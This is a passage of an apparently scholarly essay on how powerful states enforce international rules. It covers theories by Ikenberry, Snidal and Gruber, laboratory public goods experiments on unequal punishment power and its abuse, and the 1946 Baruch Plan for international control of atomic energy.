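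### Ikenberry on leaders that bind themselves

Dominant states have founded many of the institutions that limit them, although a simple calculation of interests suggests they should obey rules only when it suits them. *After Victory* (Ikenberry 2000) begins its explanation at the end of a great war, when the winner has far more power than it is used to. The winner can dominate the other states, abandon them, or build institutions that constrain every state, including itself.

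In the last option, weaker states accept an order that suits the winner, and in return the winner gives up some of its freedom to push them around. Because the weaker states accept the order willingly, the winner has to police them less, and they may keep to it after the winner's lead has shrunk. Ikenberry (2005) writes in *Power and liberal order* that the United States saw a rule-based order as one that "conserves its power, and extends its influence into the future".

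Self-binding of this sort raises L in the compliance condition. If a leader breaks its own rules, its partners can withdraw the bases, markets and diplomatic support they had given freely, without having to win a war. If these are worth even 1 per period to a leader that would otherwise lose 0.5 per period, its total loss rises from 4.5 to 13.5 and it complies.

Ikenberry expects a leader to manage this best when the gap in power is wide and the states involved are democracies. A wide gap gives the leader more to offer and the others more to fear. Democracies make more believable partners because foreigners can see how they reach decisions and can lobby them. He tests the idea on three settlements:

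- In 1815 Britain wanted binding arrangements, but a proposed general security guarantee failed, mainly because autocracies could not commit themselves. Tsar Alexander ran Russian foreign policy according to his own eccentric ideas.
- In 1919 a deal was within reach. Ikenberry blames its failure largely on Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and on the clumsy use of American power.
- In 1945 the United States was far stronger than its partners, most of the states that mattered to it were democracies, and it built an unprecedented set of institutions, including NATO.

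The second case is somewhat weak evidence for the theory, since almost any failure can be blamed on a difficult president. The third is stronger because many scholars expected the Western alliance to loosen after the Soviet Union collapsed, yet it held together through the 1990s. Still, Ikenberry acknowledges that the United States tried to bind other states while leaving itself as free as possible.

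In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller praises the book but doubts that "binding institutions" have the effects Ikenberry attributes to them. Lanoszka (2011), in *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness*, discusses other critics, who point to American conduct in Southeast Asia and Latin America during the Cold War, where the United States showed much less restraint. That objection is serious for a global rule, because a leading state may bind itself in its dealings with rich democracies whose help it wants and behave quite differently towards all other states.

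If Ikenberry is right, leading states will sometimes obey a rule even when breaking it would benefit them in the short term. A state's obedience to a rule it never wanted to break is almost no evidence either way. It would count against his view if a leading state regularly dropped rules as soon as they became burdensome, or if its partners stayed only because leaving would hurt them too much.

### Snidal on benevolent and coercive leaders

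Ikenberry's argument is partly a reworking of hegemonic stability theory, which holds that international cooperation needs a hegemon, a state much stronger than all the others. The economist Charles Kindleberger developed the idea by studying the Great Depression, which he blamed partly on the lack of any state willing and able to stabilize the world economy. This stability is a public good, meaning everyone can enjoy it whether or not they helped pay for it.

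Duncan Snidal (International Organization, 1985) distinguished two versions of hegemonic stability theory that others had treated as one. In the first, a benevolent leader provides a shared good at its own expense. In the second, a coercive leader makes the other states contribute, much as a government collects taxes. Suppose a good costs 40 and is worth 60 to a large state and 10 to each of four small ones. A benevolent leader pays the full 40 and has a net gain of 20, while each small state gains 10 without paying. A coercive leader might charge each small state 8 and pay the remaining 8 itself, which leaves it with a net gain of 52 and each small state with 2.

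Everybody gains in both cases, so coercion does not necessarily make the weak worse off. Lanoszka makes the same point about Robert Gilpin, who thought a hegemon could tax weaker states for public goods and tilt the benefits towards itself. But if the charge rose from 8 to 12, each small state would be 2 worse off than with no leader. Whether leadership is coercive is therefore a separate question from whether it is exploitative.

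The benevolent version predicts that the leader will carry more than its share of the cost and that the order will weaken as the leader does. An order that flourished after its leader declined would be evidence against this version, as would a leader supported by its followers' payments. The coercive version predicts that contributions will rise and fall with the leader's ability to demand them. Evidence against it would be weak states that kept paying long after anyone could force them to.

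Snidal concluded that a hegemon's decline can make the outcome both better overall and fairer. This could happen in the example if the large state's share of both power and benefits fell from 60 to 30 and the other four states' shares rose to 17.5 each. The large state would no longer pay 40 alone for a benefit of 30, so it would need contributions. The others would together outweigh it by 70 to 30 and could bargain over the terms. If the states failed to agree, nobody would provide the good. The outcome depends on whether medium-sized states can act together, and Snidal thought earlier theorists had been too quick to assume that they could not. In *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, Hovi and Rasch (1986) supported his conclusion but found his defence of it ill-founded, and offered a different model.

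Gowa recounts in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* that critics also attacked the theory for treating free trade as a public good, since a country can shut another out of its markets. That criticism has less force against a rule that prevents a global catastrophe such as a pandemic, because nobody can exclude a country from the benefits of prevention.

### Gruber on joining because the old option has gone

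Both of Snidal's leaders can leave their followers better off. In *Ruling the World*, Lloyd Gruber uses "go-it-alone power" to explain why some institutions keep members that they leave worse off than before. States that would benefit from a new arrangement even without the rest can go ahead with it, and the others can then no longer choose to keep things as they were.

A weak state might have a payoff of 10 before its larger neighbours form a bloc. Once the bloc exists, the state's payoff is 7 if it joins and 4 if it stays out, because its exports are diverted. It joins voluntarily and stays, although it is 3 worse off than before the bloc formed. Gruber applied this reasoning to European monetary union and to NAFTA, the trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico. According to Cafruny's (2001) review of *Ruling the World*, Gruber argued that the main schools of international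 relations wrongly assume that cooperation benefits every party. Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, credits Gruber with new insight into why states join such bodies but disagrees with his explanation of why the bodies have grown in number and strength.

Go-it-alone power is hard to fit into Hardin's formula. The weak state agreed to join, and its larger neighbours may never have threatened anyone, so they have not clearly coerced it. But its agreement shows only that joining was better than being left out. Testing Gruber's explanation of a particular institution requires comparing how its members are doing with how they were doing before it existed, or would have been doing without it. The explanation fails if the weak members gained, if outsiders did just as well as members, or if the strong states had to compensate reluctant members because the arrangement could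 not work without them.

That last possibility matters a great deal when a single violator can cause a disaster. Strong states cannot go it alone if an outsider can build the forbidden weapon, so they could make Gruber's kind of offer only to states that cannot build it.

Gruber and Ikenberry can both explain why weak states remain members for a long time, so long membership does not favor either account. The leader's behavior when a rule goes against its interests is a more useful test. Ikenberry expects the leader to obey some such rules. Gruber's argument explains why weak states stay, but it gives the leader no particular reason to restrain itself.

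### When the leader's advantage is growing

A leading state's prospects can matter more than its present strength. Suppose that breaking a rule would bring it a gain of 10 now and a loss of 2 in the next period. If the loss stayed at 2 in every later period, the losses would total 18 after discounting, which is more than the gain, and the state would comply. If the state were pulling ahead, so that others could hurt it 20 per cent less each period, the total would be only about 6.4 and it would break the rule. A leading state in decline would face growing losses and have more reason to obey.

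Ikenberry treats a wide power gap as an opportunity to build institutions, but his theory also implies that a leader that expects the gap to widen forever has little use for rules that would protect it later. In 2005 he thought growing American dominance was already straining the order, because it worried other states and made it easier for the United States to act alone. He still expected Washington to return to rules, partly to prepare for a world "after unipolarity" in which China and India would be stronger. Snidal's coercive leader would raise its charges as its power grew. In Gruber's account, the strong would need the weak less and less, and could offer them worse terms.

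*Equilibrium Trade Regimes* (Carvalho, Monte and Ornelas, 2025) models a world in which the largest economy chooses in each period between trade by rules and trade by power, and chance decides who leads next. Keeping rules is easy, but setting them up again after someone has dropped them is hard. A leader that is merely the largest would do better in the short run by using its power, yet it may keep the rules because it expects that another leader will one day be able to use power against it. The rules survive this way only if leaders are patient and lose their position often enough. Rebuilding the rules must also be moderately hard. If it is very easy, a leader can drop them knowing that a later hegemon will restore them, and if it is very hard, nobody sets them up in the first place.

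In the model by Carvalho and colleagues, a true hegemon always keeps the rules it inherits because it needs them to attract small countries. The model assumes that these countries would expect a hegemon to exploit them so badly in power-based deals that they would rather not take part. If staying out would hurt weak countries more than joining, as in Gruber's examples, the hegemon loses this reason for restraint. The assumption also fits trade better than a ban on a dangerous technology, where the enforcer mostly wants weak states to refrain from something and does not need them to join in.

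In the model, leaders can also use power to prolong their own lead, which makes dropping the rules more tempting. But a leader that drops them makes its successors more likely to rule by power too, and those successors will be harder to dislodge. The fear of being stuck under such a successor can outweigh the temptation, unless the leader is certain that it will never be overtaken.

In this model, two rival leaders sustain rules less easily than many small ones, because each rival can exploit its market power or leave the other to carry the burden. The result resembles the comparison between two states of 40 and ten states of 10, although this model does not require anyone to win a war.

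Recent American policy is a hard test for Ikenberry's theory. In an interview with Maben (2026), *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*, he said that the order's collapse had become more likely and that the Trump administration was actively trying to dismantle it. He added that institutions are "very hard to kill" and that formally leaving NATO would take an act of Congress, though a president could hollow the alliance out. Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly describes both defection by major powers and persistent resilience, and expects any new order to come from middle powers, regional bodies or private and transgovernmental networks.

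The survival of institutions supports part of Ikenberry's theory. His claim about the leader, that American democracy would make American promises hard to reverse, looks weaker. He now thinks that polarized societies find it harder to make international commitments, and that Congress would have to take back powers over tariffs and security before other countries could trust the United States again.

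## Laboratory experiments with unequal power to punish

The compliance condition assumes that a state weighs its gains against its losses, but people are less predictable. In experiments, many pay to punish a cheater they will never meet again, and some punish people who have done nothing wrong. Experimenters can also give one randomly chosen player far more power than the rest and observe the effects, which nobody can do with states.

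### A round of the public goods game

Most of these experiments use the public goods game. Each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally among all the players, including any who put in nothing.

Suppose A, B, C and D have 20 tokens each, and the experimenter doubles the pot and splits it equally. If all four contribute everything, the pot grows from 80 to 160 and each player ends with 40. If D keeps everything while the others contribute everything, the pot grows from 60 to 120 and each player receives 30, so D ends with 50 and the others with 30. Whatever the others do, a player ends with 10 more by keeping all 20 tokens than by contributing them. But if all four keep everything, each ends with only 20.

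Many versions add a second stage, in which players see what the others contributed and can pay to reduce their earnings. Suppose each token spent on punishment takes three from the target. If A spends 4 tokens punishing D, A is left with 26 and D with 38, which is less than the 40 D would have earned by contributing. If D contributes in the next round, A earns 40 instead of 30 and more than recovers the cost. B and C gain the same 10 tokens without paying, so each player would prefer that someone else punish.

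Now suppose that only D can punish, and can do so for free. D contributes nothing but imposes an 11-token fine on anyone else who does the same. The others would gain 10 tokens by not contributing and lose 11 in fines, so they contribute. D ends the round with 50 tokens and the others with 30 each. The others are still better off than if nobody had contributed.

### Cooperation

Unequal power does not necessarily make groups cooperate less. *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma* (Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace, 2010) compared groups of four in which everyone could punish equally well with groups in which one player's punishments did more damage than the others', using two equal and four unequal arrangements. The researchers explain why inequality could either raise or lower cooperation. A strong player can discipline free riders without waiting for help, but has less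 to fear from the others and may not care to enforce anything. After adjusting for the average power in each group, they found that unequal groups cooperated as much as equal ones and were just as efficient.

A strong member can even help by making it obvious who should act. In another experiment, one player could steal from three others, and any of the three could pay to reverse the theft and have the thief fined. When all three faced the same cost, and reversing a theft was worth it, players stole 39 per cent of the time. When one of the three could reverse thefts slightly more cheaply, the others mostly left the job to that player, and the theft rate fell to 21 per cent. Giving one player this advantage also lowered the theft rate, from 63 to 41 per cent, when reversing a theft cost more than the punisher got back.

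A different kind of inequality, in how much members gain from contributing, seems to make enforcement harder. In *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, Reuben and Riedl studied groups in which some members gain by contributing even if nobody else does, rather like Snidal's benevolent leader. Punishment raised contributions less in these groups than in ordinary ones, partly because members aimed it less at the worst free riders.

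Results from two-player games are less encouraging. In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015), 120 participants played 50-round prisoner's dilemmas. If both players cooperated, each earned 1 unit, and if both defected, neither earned anything. If only one defected, the defector earned 3 units and the cooperator lost 2. After each round, a player could pay 1 unit to punish the other, which took 4 units from the target if the punisher was strong and 1 if the punisher was weak. Everyone played one game against a partner of the same type and one against a partner of the other type. Players could sit out any round.

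Both weak and strong players cooperated more when their partner was strong. Weak players cooperated in 77 per cent of rounds with a strong partner and 70 per cent with a weak one. For strong players, the figures were 84 and 78 per cent. Actual punishment, however, did not increase cooperation. Weak players who defected against a cooperative partner cooperated next time in 43 per cent of cases if the partner did not punish them and 35 per cent if the partner did, which is not a clear difference. Between two strong players, punishment reduced cooperation in the next round from 71 to 22 per cent.

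Weak players retaliated against strong partners at 21 per cent of opportunities, and strong players did so at 24 per cent. Nobody retaliated against a weak partner. These percentages are rough because there were only 107 opportunities. The researchers had expected weak players to accept punishment without retaliating, as female cleaner fish do when a larger male chases them for cheating. Weak players also sat out 19 per cent of rounds with strong partners, compared with 12 per cent with weak ones.

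Players in that game could only cooperate or defect, so those already cooperating could not respond to punishment by cooperating more. *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2016) removed that limit in a follow-up with another 120 people. Players chose how long to cooperate, from zero to five seconds, and a strong player's punishment cost the target six units. Weak players again cooperated more with strong partners (a median of 3.3 seconds) than with weak ones (2.5 seconds). Punishment again had no visible effect on the target's next move. Both types of player retaliated, this time without a clear difference between weak and strong partners.

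The paper suggests that the threat of punishment may make people cooperate even if carrying it out does not. That would support deterrence but count against imposing sanctions. But the punishments were mild. In the first game, a lone defector punished by a strong partner ended the round with −1, while the partner, whose own payoff fell by punishing, ended with −3. A player who mainly wanted to beat the other therefore had no reason to stop defecting. Players also could not escalate, because each punishment had a fixed size.

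Much heavier punishment does produce obedience, but the losses from punishment can exceed the gains from obedience. In an experiment with 96 American undergraduates, everyone could spend one unit to take 50 from another member of a group of four. Average contributions rose from 14 of 20 units in the first round to more than 19 by the fifth. Players used less than a tenth of the punishment available, yet the average player lost 460 units over six rounds. If nobody had contributed or punished, each would have earned 120. The experiment lasted only six rounds, so it cannot show whether the players would eventually have stopped punishing and benefited from the higher contributions.

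In the largest study of the subject, punishment also increased obedience without reliably improving welfare. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay 2025) covers 7,100 participants and 360 versions of the game. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on payoffs ranged from a 43 per cent gain to a 44 per cent loss. Higher contributions are therefore weak evidence that punishment left people better off.

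Poor information also undermines enforcement, even when one player does all the punishing. Fischer, Grechenig and Meier (2016), in *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment*, put 240 students into groups of five. In some groups, the four contributors could punish one another. In the rest, only the fifth player, the "authority", could punish. Reports of each person's contribution were correct 100%, 75% or 50% of the time.

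Groups whose members punished one another and groups with a single authority did about equally well when information was perfect or very poor. When reports were right three-quarters of the time, contributors punished one another more in the early rounds, but in later rounds they also contributed more than groups with an authority. Contributors often punished people who had cooperated, which the authority hardly ever did. In the long run, inaccurate reports reduced contributions under both systems, so having a single enforcer did not make up for poor verification. The authority received a share of the pot but could not contribute to it, so it could not break the rule it enforced.

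### Shares of the gain

In the experiment by Nikiforakis and colleagues, strong players contributed about as much as weak ones but earned more, presumably because others could harm them less. Strong players contributed less than weak ones in an earlier draft of the paper, so the finding of similar contributions is somewhat uncertain. In both versions, strong players punished more, so they supplied some of the enforcement that benefited the others.

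Players can also have power without fines if they can replace their partners. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016), one "double player" played a prisoner's dilemma with each of two "single players" for 60 rounds. In some groups, the double player could replace one partner every ten rounds with a third single player, who earned nothing while waiting. Single players could not replace anyone.

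Double players earned 24.3 cents per interaction with this power and 20.7 without it, while their partners earned 19.4 and 18.8. Cooperation rose over time only in the groups with replacement, so the power seems to have enforced cooperation, but the double players received most of the benefit.

That average combines rulers who extorted their partners with rulers who did not. The researchers counted double players as extortioners if they cooperated clearly less than their partners but still made it worthwhile for the partners to cooperate. With the replacement power, 13 of 29 double players qualified, compared with one of 17 without it. Extortioners cooperated 37 per cent of the time and their partners 59 per cent. Extortioners earned 27.1 cents per interaction and their partners 16.1 cents. In the other groups with replacement, both sides earned 22.1 cents.

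Even the extorted partners earned more than the 10 cents that mutual defection would have paid, so giving in was sensible. The few who resisted usually lost their places. Slightly more than half of the double players did not become extortioners, even though nobody could have replaced them for it. This suggests that an enforcer's character matters a good deal, but weak states have little influence over who governs a great power.

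### Abuse by the punisher

The double players could drop a partner but could not fine anyone. The experiment in *Abuse of power* (Hoeft and Mill, 2024) is probably the closest laboratory version of an enforcer that nobody can police. Its 384 participants, mostly students in Bonn, played in groups of four. One randomly chosen member of each group could punish the other three at no cost, and nobody could punish that member. The punisher kept the role for all 30 rounds. Payoffs before punishment were the same as in the worked round above.

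In half the groups, the punisher could take up to 30 tokens per round from the others, or 10 each, just enough to cancel the gain from contributing nothing. In the other half, the limit was 120, enough to wipe out everyone's earnings. The researchers also varied whether the others saw only the group's total contribution or what each member, including the punisher, had contributed.

Hoeft and Mill define abuse as punishing someone who contributed more than the punisher did. For example, a punisher who contributes 5 tokens and punishes someone who contributed 18 has abused the power by 13 tokens. By this measure, 83 per cent of punishers abused their power at least once.

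| Punisher's limit | What the others saw | Punishers who ever abused | Share of rounds in which they did so | Average abuse (tokens) | Punisher's average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tokens | Group total | 88% | 61% | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| 30 tokens | Each contribution | 83% | 53% | 5.8 | 9.5 |
| 120 tokens | Group total | 83% | 77% | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| 120 tokens | Each contribution | 79% | 45% | 4.0 | 12.3 |

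On average, punishers contributed 9.4 tokens and the other players 16.2. The punishers tended to settle on a standard within about five rounds, usually a demanding one, and enforced it consistently. If they had fined a contribution of a given size once, there was a 90 per cent chance that they would fine it again. Players contributed more after paying a fine.

With these average contributions, a punisher would earn about 39.6 tokens a round and each other player 32.8, minus any fines, compared with 20 if nobody contributed. So the typical punisher got people to cooperate but took an unfair share of the proceeds. For a weak state, the equivalent might be a treaty it resents but has good reason not to wreck.

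When the punisher's own contribution was hidden, the average frequency of abuse did not differ significantly between groups with more and less powerful punishers, but abuse grew faster under high power. It rose by about 0.17 tokens per round, compared with 0.07 under low power, or roughly 5 tokens against 2 over 30 rounds. The extra power had no strategic use, since 30 tokens were already enough to deter free riding. This is a reason to give an enforcer no more power than the rule requires.

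Transparency had a large effect, but only on the most powerful punishers. When everyone could see each contribution, these punishers abused their position less often and by about half as much, and the abuse stopped growing. Half of them contributed everything, compared with 22 per cent when their contributions were hidden. Among weaker punishers, transparency made no significant difference on average, and abuse may have grown slightly faster.

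Hoeft and Mill had predicted the opposite, that the most powerful would care least about being seen. They suggest that very powerful people may regard their position as a responsibility, while those with less power worry about losing it. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and each condition had only 24 groups, so it needs testing in a new experiment. Surprisingly, transparency helped even though the other players had no practical way to hold the punisher to account. Publishing whether an enforcer itself complies may therefore be worth doing even when nobody can act on the information.

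The word "abuse" seems fair, since participants in a related experiment, including former punishers, thought it inappropriate to punish while contributing less. Punishers might deserve to contribute less because they do the work of monitoring, but this excuse is weak when punishment is free and monitoring consists of reading three numbers. They might also be raising everyone's contributions, including their own, one step at a time, but that should apply only to the early rounds, and in most conditions abuse increased later.

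### Enforcers the group has chosen

Punishers in Bonn were chosen at random, but another experiment, with 350 people, let the players decide who should have power. Each member of a group of five began with one unit of punishment power and could give any part of it to other members, then change that allocation in every later round. Punishing cost one token per point, and the damage depended on the punisher's power.

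Contributions steadily fell in groups whose members could not transfer the power to punish, but held up and rose slightly in groups whose members could. Members tended to give power to people who had contributed and had punished free riders. These people used it to benefit the group and earned less than average.

The researchers also imposed the same round-by-round changes in power on a third set of groups, whose members could not choose them. Contributions in those groups fell, and the decline did not differ significantly from that in the groups with fixed, equal power. For concentrated power to sustain cooperation, therefore, the group had to choose a suitable member to hold it. Cooperation still fell in 10 of the 27 groups that could choose, and those 10 mostly failed to keep power with a reliable punisher.

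Elections may also make an enforcer more effective without changing how it behaves. Fischer and colleagues describe an experiment by Baldassarri and Grossman (2011) in which elected and randomly chosen authorities punished in much the same way, but people cooperated more under the elected ones.

A punisher's motives also affect cooperation. In the first experiment of *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (2025), which had 950 participants, one player received $20 and could either keep it or split it equally with another. A third player could then deduct $5 or $10 from the first player's money, whether or not the first had shared. Paying the third player a bonus for punishing undermined cooperation. Players who expect to be punished even if they share have little reason to do so. The same problem could arise if an enforcer kept the goods it seized or gained markets from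 the sanctions it imposed.

### From students to states

Governments make decisions under different conditions from students at a computer with about €15 at stake. They have advisers and rivals, and usually have longer to think than a 90-minute session allows. Some of these differences should make abuse less likely, because officials can object and voters can punish a leader. Other differences should make it more likely, since Hoeft and Mill's punishers had not sought power, whereas people who rise to lead great powers generally have.

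The weak players in that experiment also could not talk, leave or band together, as small states can. The 83 per cent figure therefore shows how common abuse can be when there are no checks, but does not predict how any particular superpower would behave. It is still evidence against the hope that ordinary decency will restrain an unchecked enforcer.

Pairs of strong players in the first game by Bone and colleagues are the closest match to two great powers. They cooperated more than any other combination, but punishment between them backfired badly. Two superpowers might likewise keep an agreement while each feared the other, then find it very hard to repair after the first sanctions. This is a suggestion rather than a finding about states, because there were so few rounds of this kind and only pennies were at stake.

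None of these games reproduces the danger of a single violator, because a player who keeps 20 tokens only shrinks the pot. This difference can change how inequality affects a group. In *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026) varied players' resources and productivity rather than their power to punish. They found that inequality could raise a group's total payoff when every contribution added something, but reduced it when contributions had to reach a threshold.

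States also have allies, and enforcement may strengthen an alliance without helping the world. In *The effect of punishment on cooperation in a multilevel public goods game* (2026), players could contribute to a local group or to a global one that contained it. Punishment led some groups to cooperate globally and others only locally.

Letting players choose their enforcer is the safeguard with the best experimental support, because the researchers compared the same distributions of power with and without that choice. But the players could take back the power they had given, whereas a superpower's allies can withdraw only their own support.

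Repeated play can help or hurt. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) notes earlier evidence that the gains from punishment can exceed its costs if the game lasts long enough and nobody can take revenge. Bone and colleagues cite the paper's own experiment as showing that punishment can reduce earnings even over a long game when revenge is possible. Repetition also gave Hoeft and Mill's punishers time to learn how much they could get away with. In earlier experiments, a new punisher took over each round, so nobody could count on staying exempt. Rotation might therefore be a useful check, if states could rotate real power.

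The effect of exit is harder to judge because none of these experiments varied it on its own. Strong and weak players cooperated about equally in games where they could sit out, but those games also allowed retaliation and charged players for punishing. Weak players may have used exit mainly when staying paid badly. In the follow-up by Bone and colleagues, people could earn something even when a partner cooperated less, and players sat out only 3 per cent of rounds, down from 11 per cent in the first experiment. The extortion experiment shows the danger of letting only one side choose its partner. In all these games, though, players who left only missed a round and could not use the time to build a weapon.

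## The Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy

In June 1946, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put its weapons programme under an international authority if every other country agreed never to build a bomb. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the offer at the United Nations, and it became known as the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union refused it and tested its first bomb three years later.

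The United States and the Soviet Union had started to disagree before anyone wrote a plan. In December 1945, they and Britain proposed that the UN set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to control the new weapon. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, describes a trade over the Commission's terms. The Americans got a promise that it would proceed "by separate stages", so that they would not have to share bomb secrets before safeguards existed. The Soviets got the Commission to answer to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members, including the Soviet Union, could veto a decision. The later talks broke down largely over stages and the veto.

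### An authority that would own the dangerous plants

The American plan started with a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and a board of technical consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was the most influential consultant. The two groups' report came out in March 1946.

The consultants rejected the obvious scheme, in which countries would run their own atomic industries, promise not to make bombs and admit inspectors. Making reactor fuel and making a bomb involve mostly the same steps, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended. They would also have to be so numerous and intrusive that Americans would hate them as much as anyone. Worse, as long as countries owned plants that could make bomb material, each would fear the others and so have a reason to cheat.

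Under the Baruch Plan, an Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make bomb material. It would do its own research, on weapons as well as power, so that no government could overtake it in secret. Countries could run less dangerous facilities under licence. Any government that mined uranium for itself would break the rules, whatever its purpose, so inspectors would only have to find the mine.

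The scheme relied partly on bad science. The consultants hoped to "denature" the fuel for national reactors by contaminating it so that it would be hard to use in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that other scientists soon criticized the idea and that it has never worked in practice.

The consultants dealt with unequal power mainly by choosing where to put the plants. In 1946 the big American plants were at Oak Ridge and Hanford. The consultants conceded in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that other countries therefore had no protection except "the security that resides in our own peaceful purposes", or secret bomb programmes of their own. A republican theorist would call dependence on American intentions domination. The consultants proposed spreading the Authority's plants and stockpiles among countries to keep a "strategic balance".

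The Authority could not have defended a plant against the country where it stood, and the consultants thought any UN guard would be "little more than a token". But a government that seized the plants on its soil would face others with similar plants on theirs. If four countries each had a quarter of the plants and one seized its share, the other three could take over theirs and together make bombs three times as fast. They would also have time to do so, since the consultants estimated that the first country would need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war.

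The treaty would thus have created something like the rough equality that Hart thought made punishment fairly safe, but only among the countries that had plants. The consultants promised security to the "major powers", and a small country with no plant would still have depended on its neighbours' goodwill.

The technical advisers prescribed no punishments. They expected the seizure of a plant to lead to war but thought technical advisers should not say who should start it. One of them imagined a ruler of "Ruritania" who sends soldiers to expel the Authority's staff. The other members would ask what had happened to their inspectors, get no satisfactory answer and go to war with conventional weapons, bombing the seized plant first.

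### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Baruch, who was 75, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. He kept the Authority but let private companies go on mining under its supervision.

Baruch's main addition was enforcement. He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences such as possessing a bomb, separating the material for one or seizing a plant. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb, he wanted a simple majority to decide. He feared that there might be only three months' warning, too little for a long debate. When he met Acheson's committee and Lilienthal's consultants, they unanimously opposed the idea as unworkable in the politics of the time, but Truman approved it.

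Baruch's proposal to remove the veto over punishment made coercion more mutual on paper, because the United States would lose its veto too. But a year earlier, American officials had insisted on a veto in the UN Charter because they would not let other countries order American troops into action. In 1948, a Senate committee said that all the great powers would still vigorously oppose giving up the veto over the use of force. Baruch's proposal was an exception, made when American officials assumed that the violator would be the Soviet Union or one of its allies.

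The voting figures help explain why the Soviets objected. The Atomic Energy Commission had twelve members, the eleven on the Security Council plus Canada, and in its main votes only Poland sided with the Soviet Union. Without a veto, the Soviet government would have needed several more supporters to avoid punishment, while the United States already had plenty.

Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto Baruch was fighting over hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without the Council's permission, and a vote would not make them any stronger. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto was strategically irrelevant. That seems slightly too strong, because a lawful vote for punishment could have helped Washington recruit allies for a war. But they are right about punishing the United States, since other states would still have had to carry out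 the punishment even if the Council had voted for it.

### Who would have been exposed at each stage

Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile only once an adequate system of control was working. Nobody published a timetable, and the consultants said only that control of raw materials had to come first, leaving most of the rest to negotiation. The table shows the order that the American proposals implied.

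| Stage | What would happen | Soviet exposure | American exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | The United States explains some theory and goes on making bombs | Faces a country with atomic bombs and has none | Might shorten a rival's programme by a year or so |
| Survey | Inspectors look for uranium in every country | Reveals its uranium and perhaps its secret plants | Reveals its uranium but keeps its bombs |
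| Control of raw materials | The Authority takes charge of uranium and thorium | Loses the means to build its own bomb | Loses new supplies but keeps its bombs |
| Transfer of plants | The Authority takes over American plants and builds others abroad | Faces a country that could still seize most of the working plants | Loses its lead as others gain plants and experience |
| Disposal of bombs | The United States dismantles its bombs, and their fuel goes to peaceful uses | Faces a country with more experience of making bombs | Loses its main counterweight to the Soviet army |

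For most of this sequence, the United States could have withdrawn with its bombs intact and a good idea of where the Soviet Union kept its uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared it to a card game in which the Soviets held two cards, American ignorance of their science and of their uranium, and Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

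The consultants had been open about this advantage. They wrote in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that if the plan collapsed during the transition, "we shall be in a favorable position with regard to atomic ...". That reassured Congress and gave Moscow a good reason to refuse. The Americans may have fully intended to give up their bombs at the last stage, but by then the Soviet Union would have had no bomb or secret programme to make them do so. In terms of the compliance condition, the United States would have lost very little by stopping one stage early.

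The Commission's majority proposed that the Commission itself decide when each stage was complete. This would have let a body in which ten of the twelve members sided with Washington decide when Washington had to disarm.

The Americans worried about the last stage, with some reason. Their army had shrunk to about 1.4 million by mid-1946, while the Soviet Union had kept large forces in Europe. Vannevar Bush, a government science adviser on Acheson's committee, warned that giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviets militarily superior. The treaty covered atomic weapons, in which the United States led, but not conventional forces, in which the Soviet Union was stronger.

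Smaller steps might have shared the risk more evenly. The United States could have dismantled one bomb for every Soviet region that inspectors surveyed. But it had only about seven bombs in early 1946, when one American war plan assumed 196, and the exchange would soon have revealed how few it had. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that a balanced sequence is hard to design when the two sides disagree about how much each step is worth.

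### The Soviet counter-proposal

Five days later, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed reversing the order of Baruch's plan. Countries would first sign a ban on making or using atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Each government would punish violators under its own laws. Committees would meanwhile study how to check compliance, and the veto would stay.

The Soviet plan would have put nearly all the early risk on the United States, which would have destroyed its bombs before anyone had agreed on how to check for new ones. Wu reports that the Soviets themselves recognized there was no guarantee of a second agreement, on control. Destroying the bombs would also have left their fissile material, which was the hard part to make.

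Gromyko rejected international ownership as "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and said the proposed inspections were incompatible with state sovereignty. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the Americans should go on making bombs through most of the transition. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, thought any controlling organization would be "in reality, probably… American".

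Soviet archives show that Moscow's position later shifted a little. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, draws on cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October 1946, Skobeltsyn warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose all verification. On 7 November, Molotov suggested calling for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later. These bodies would have been part of the Security Council system, where the Soviets had a veto.

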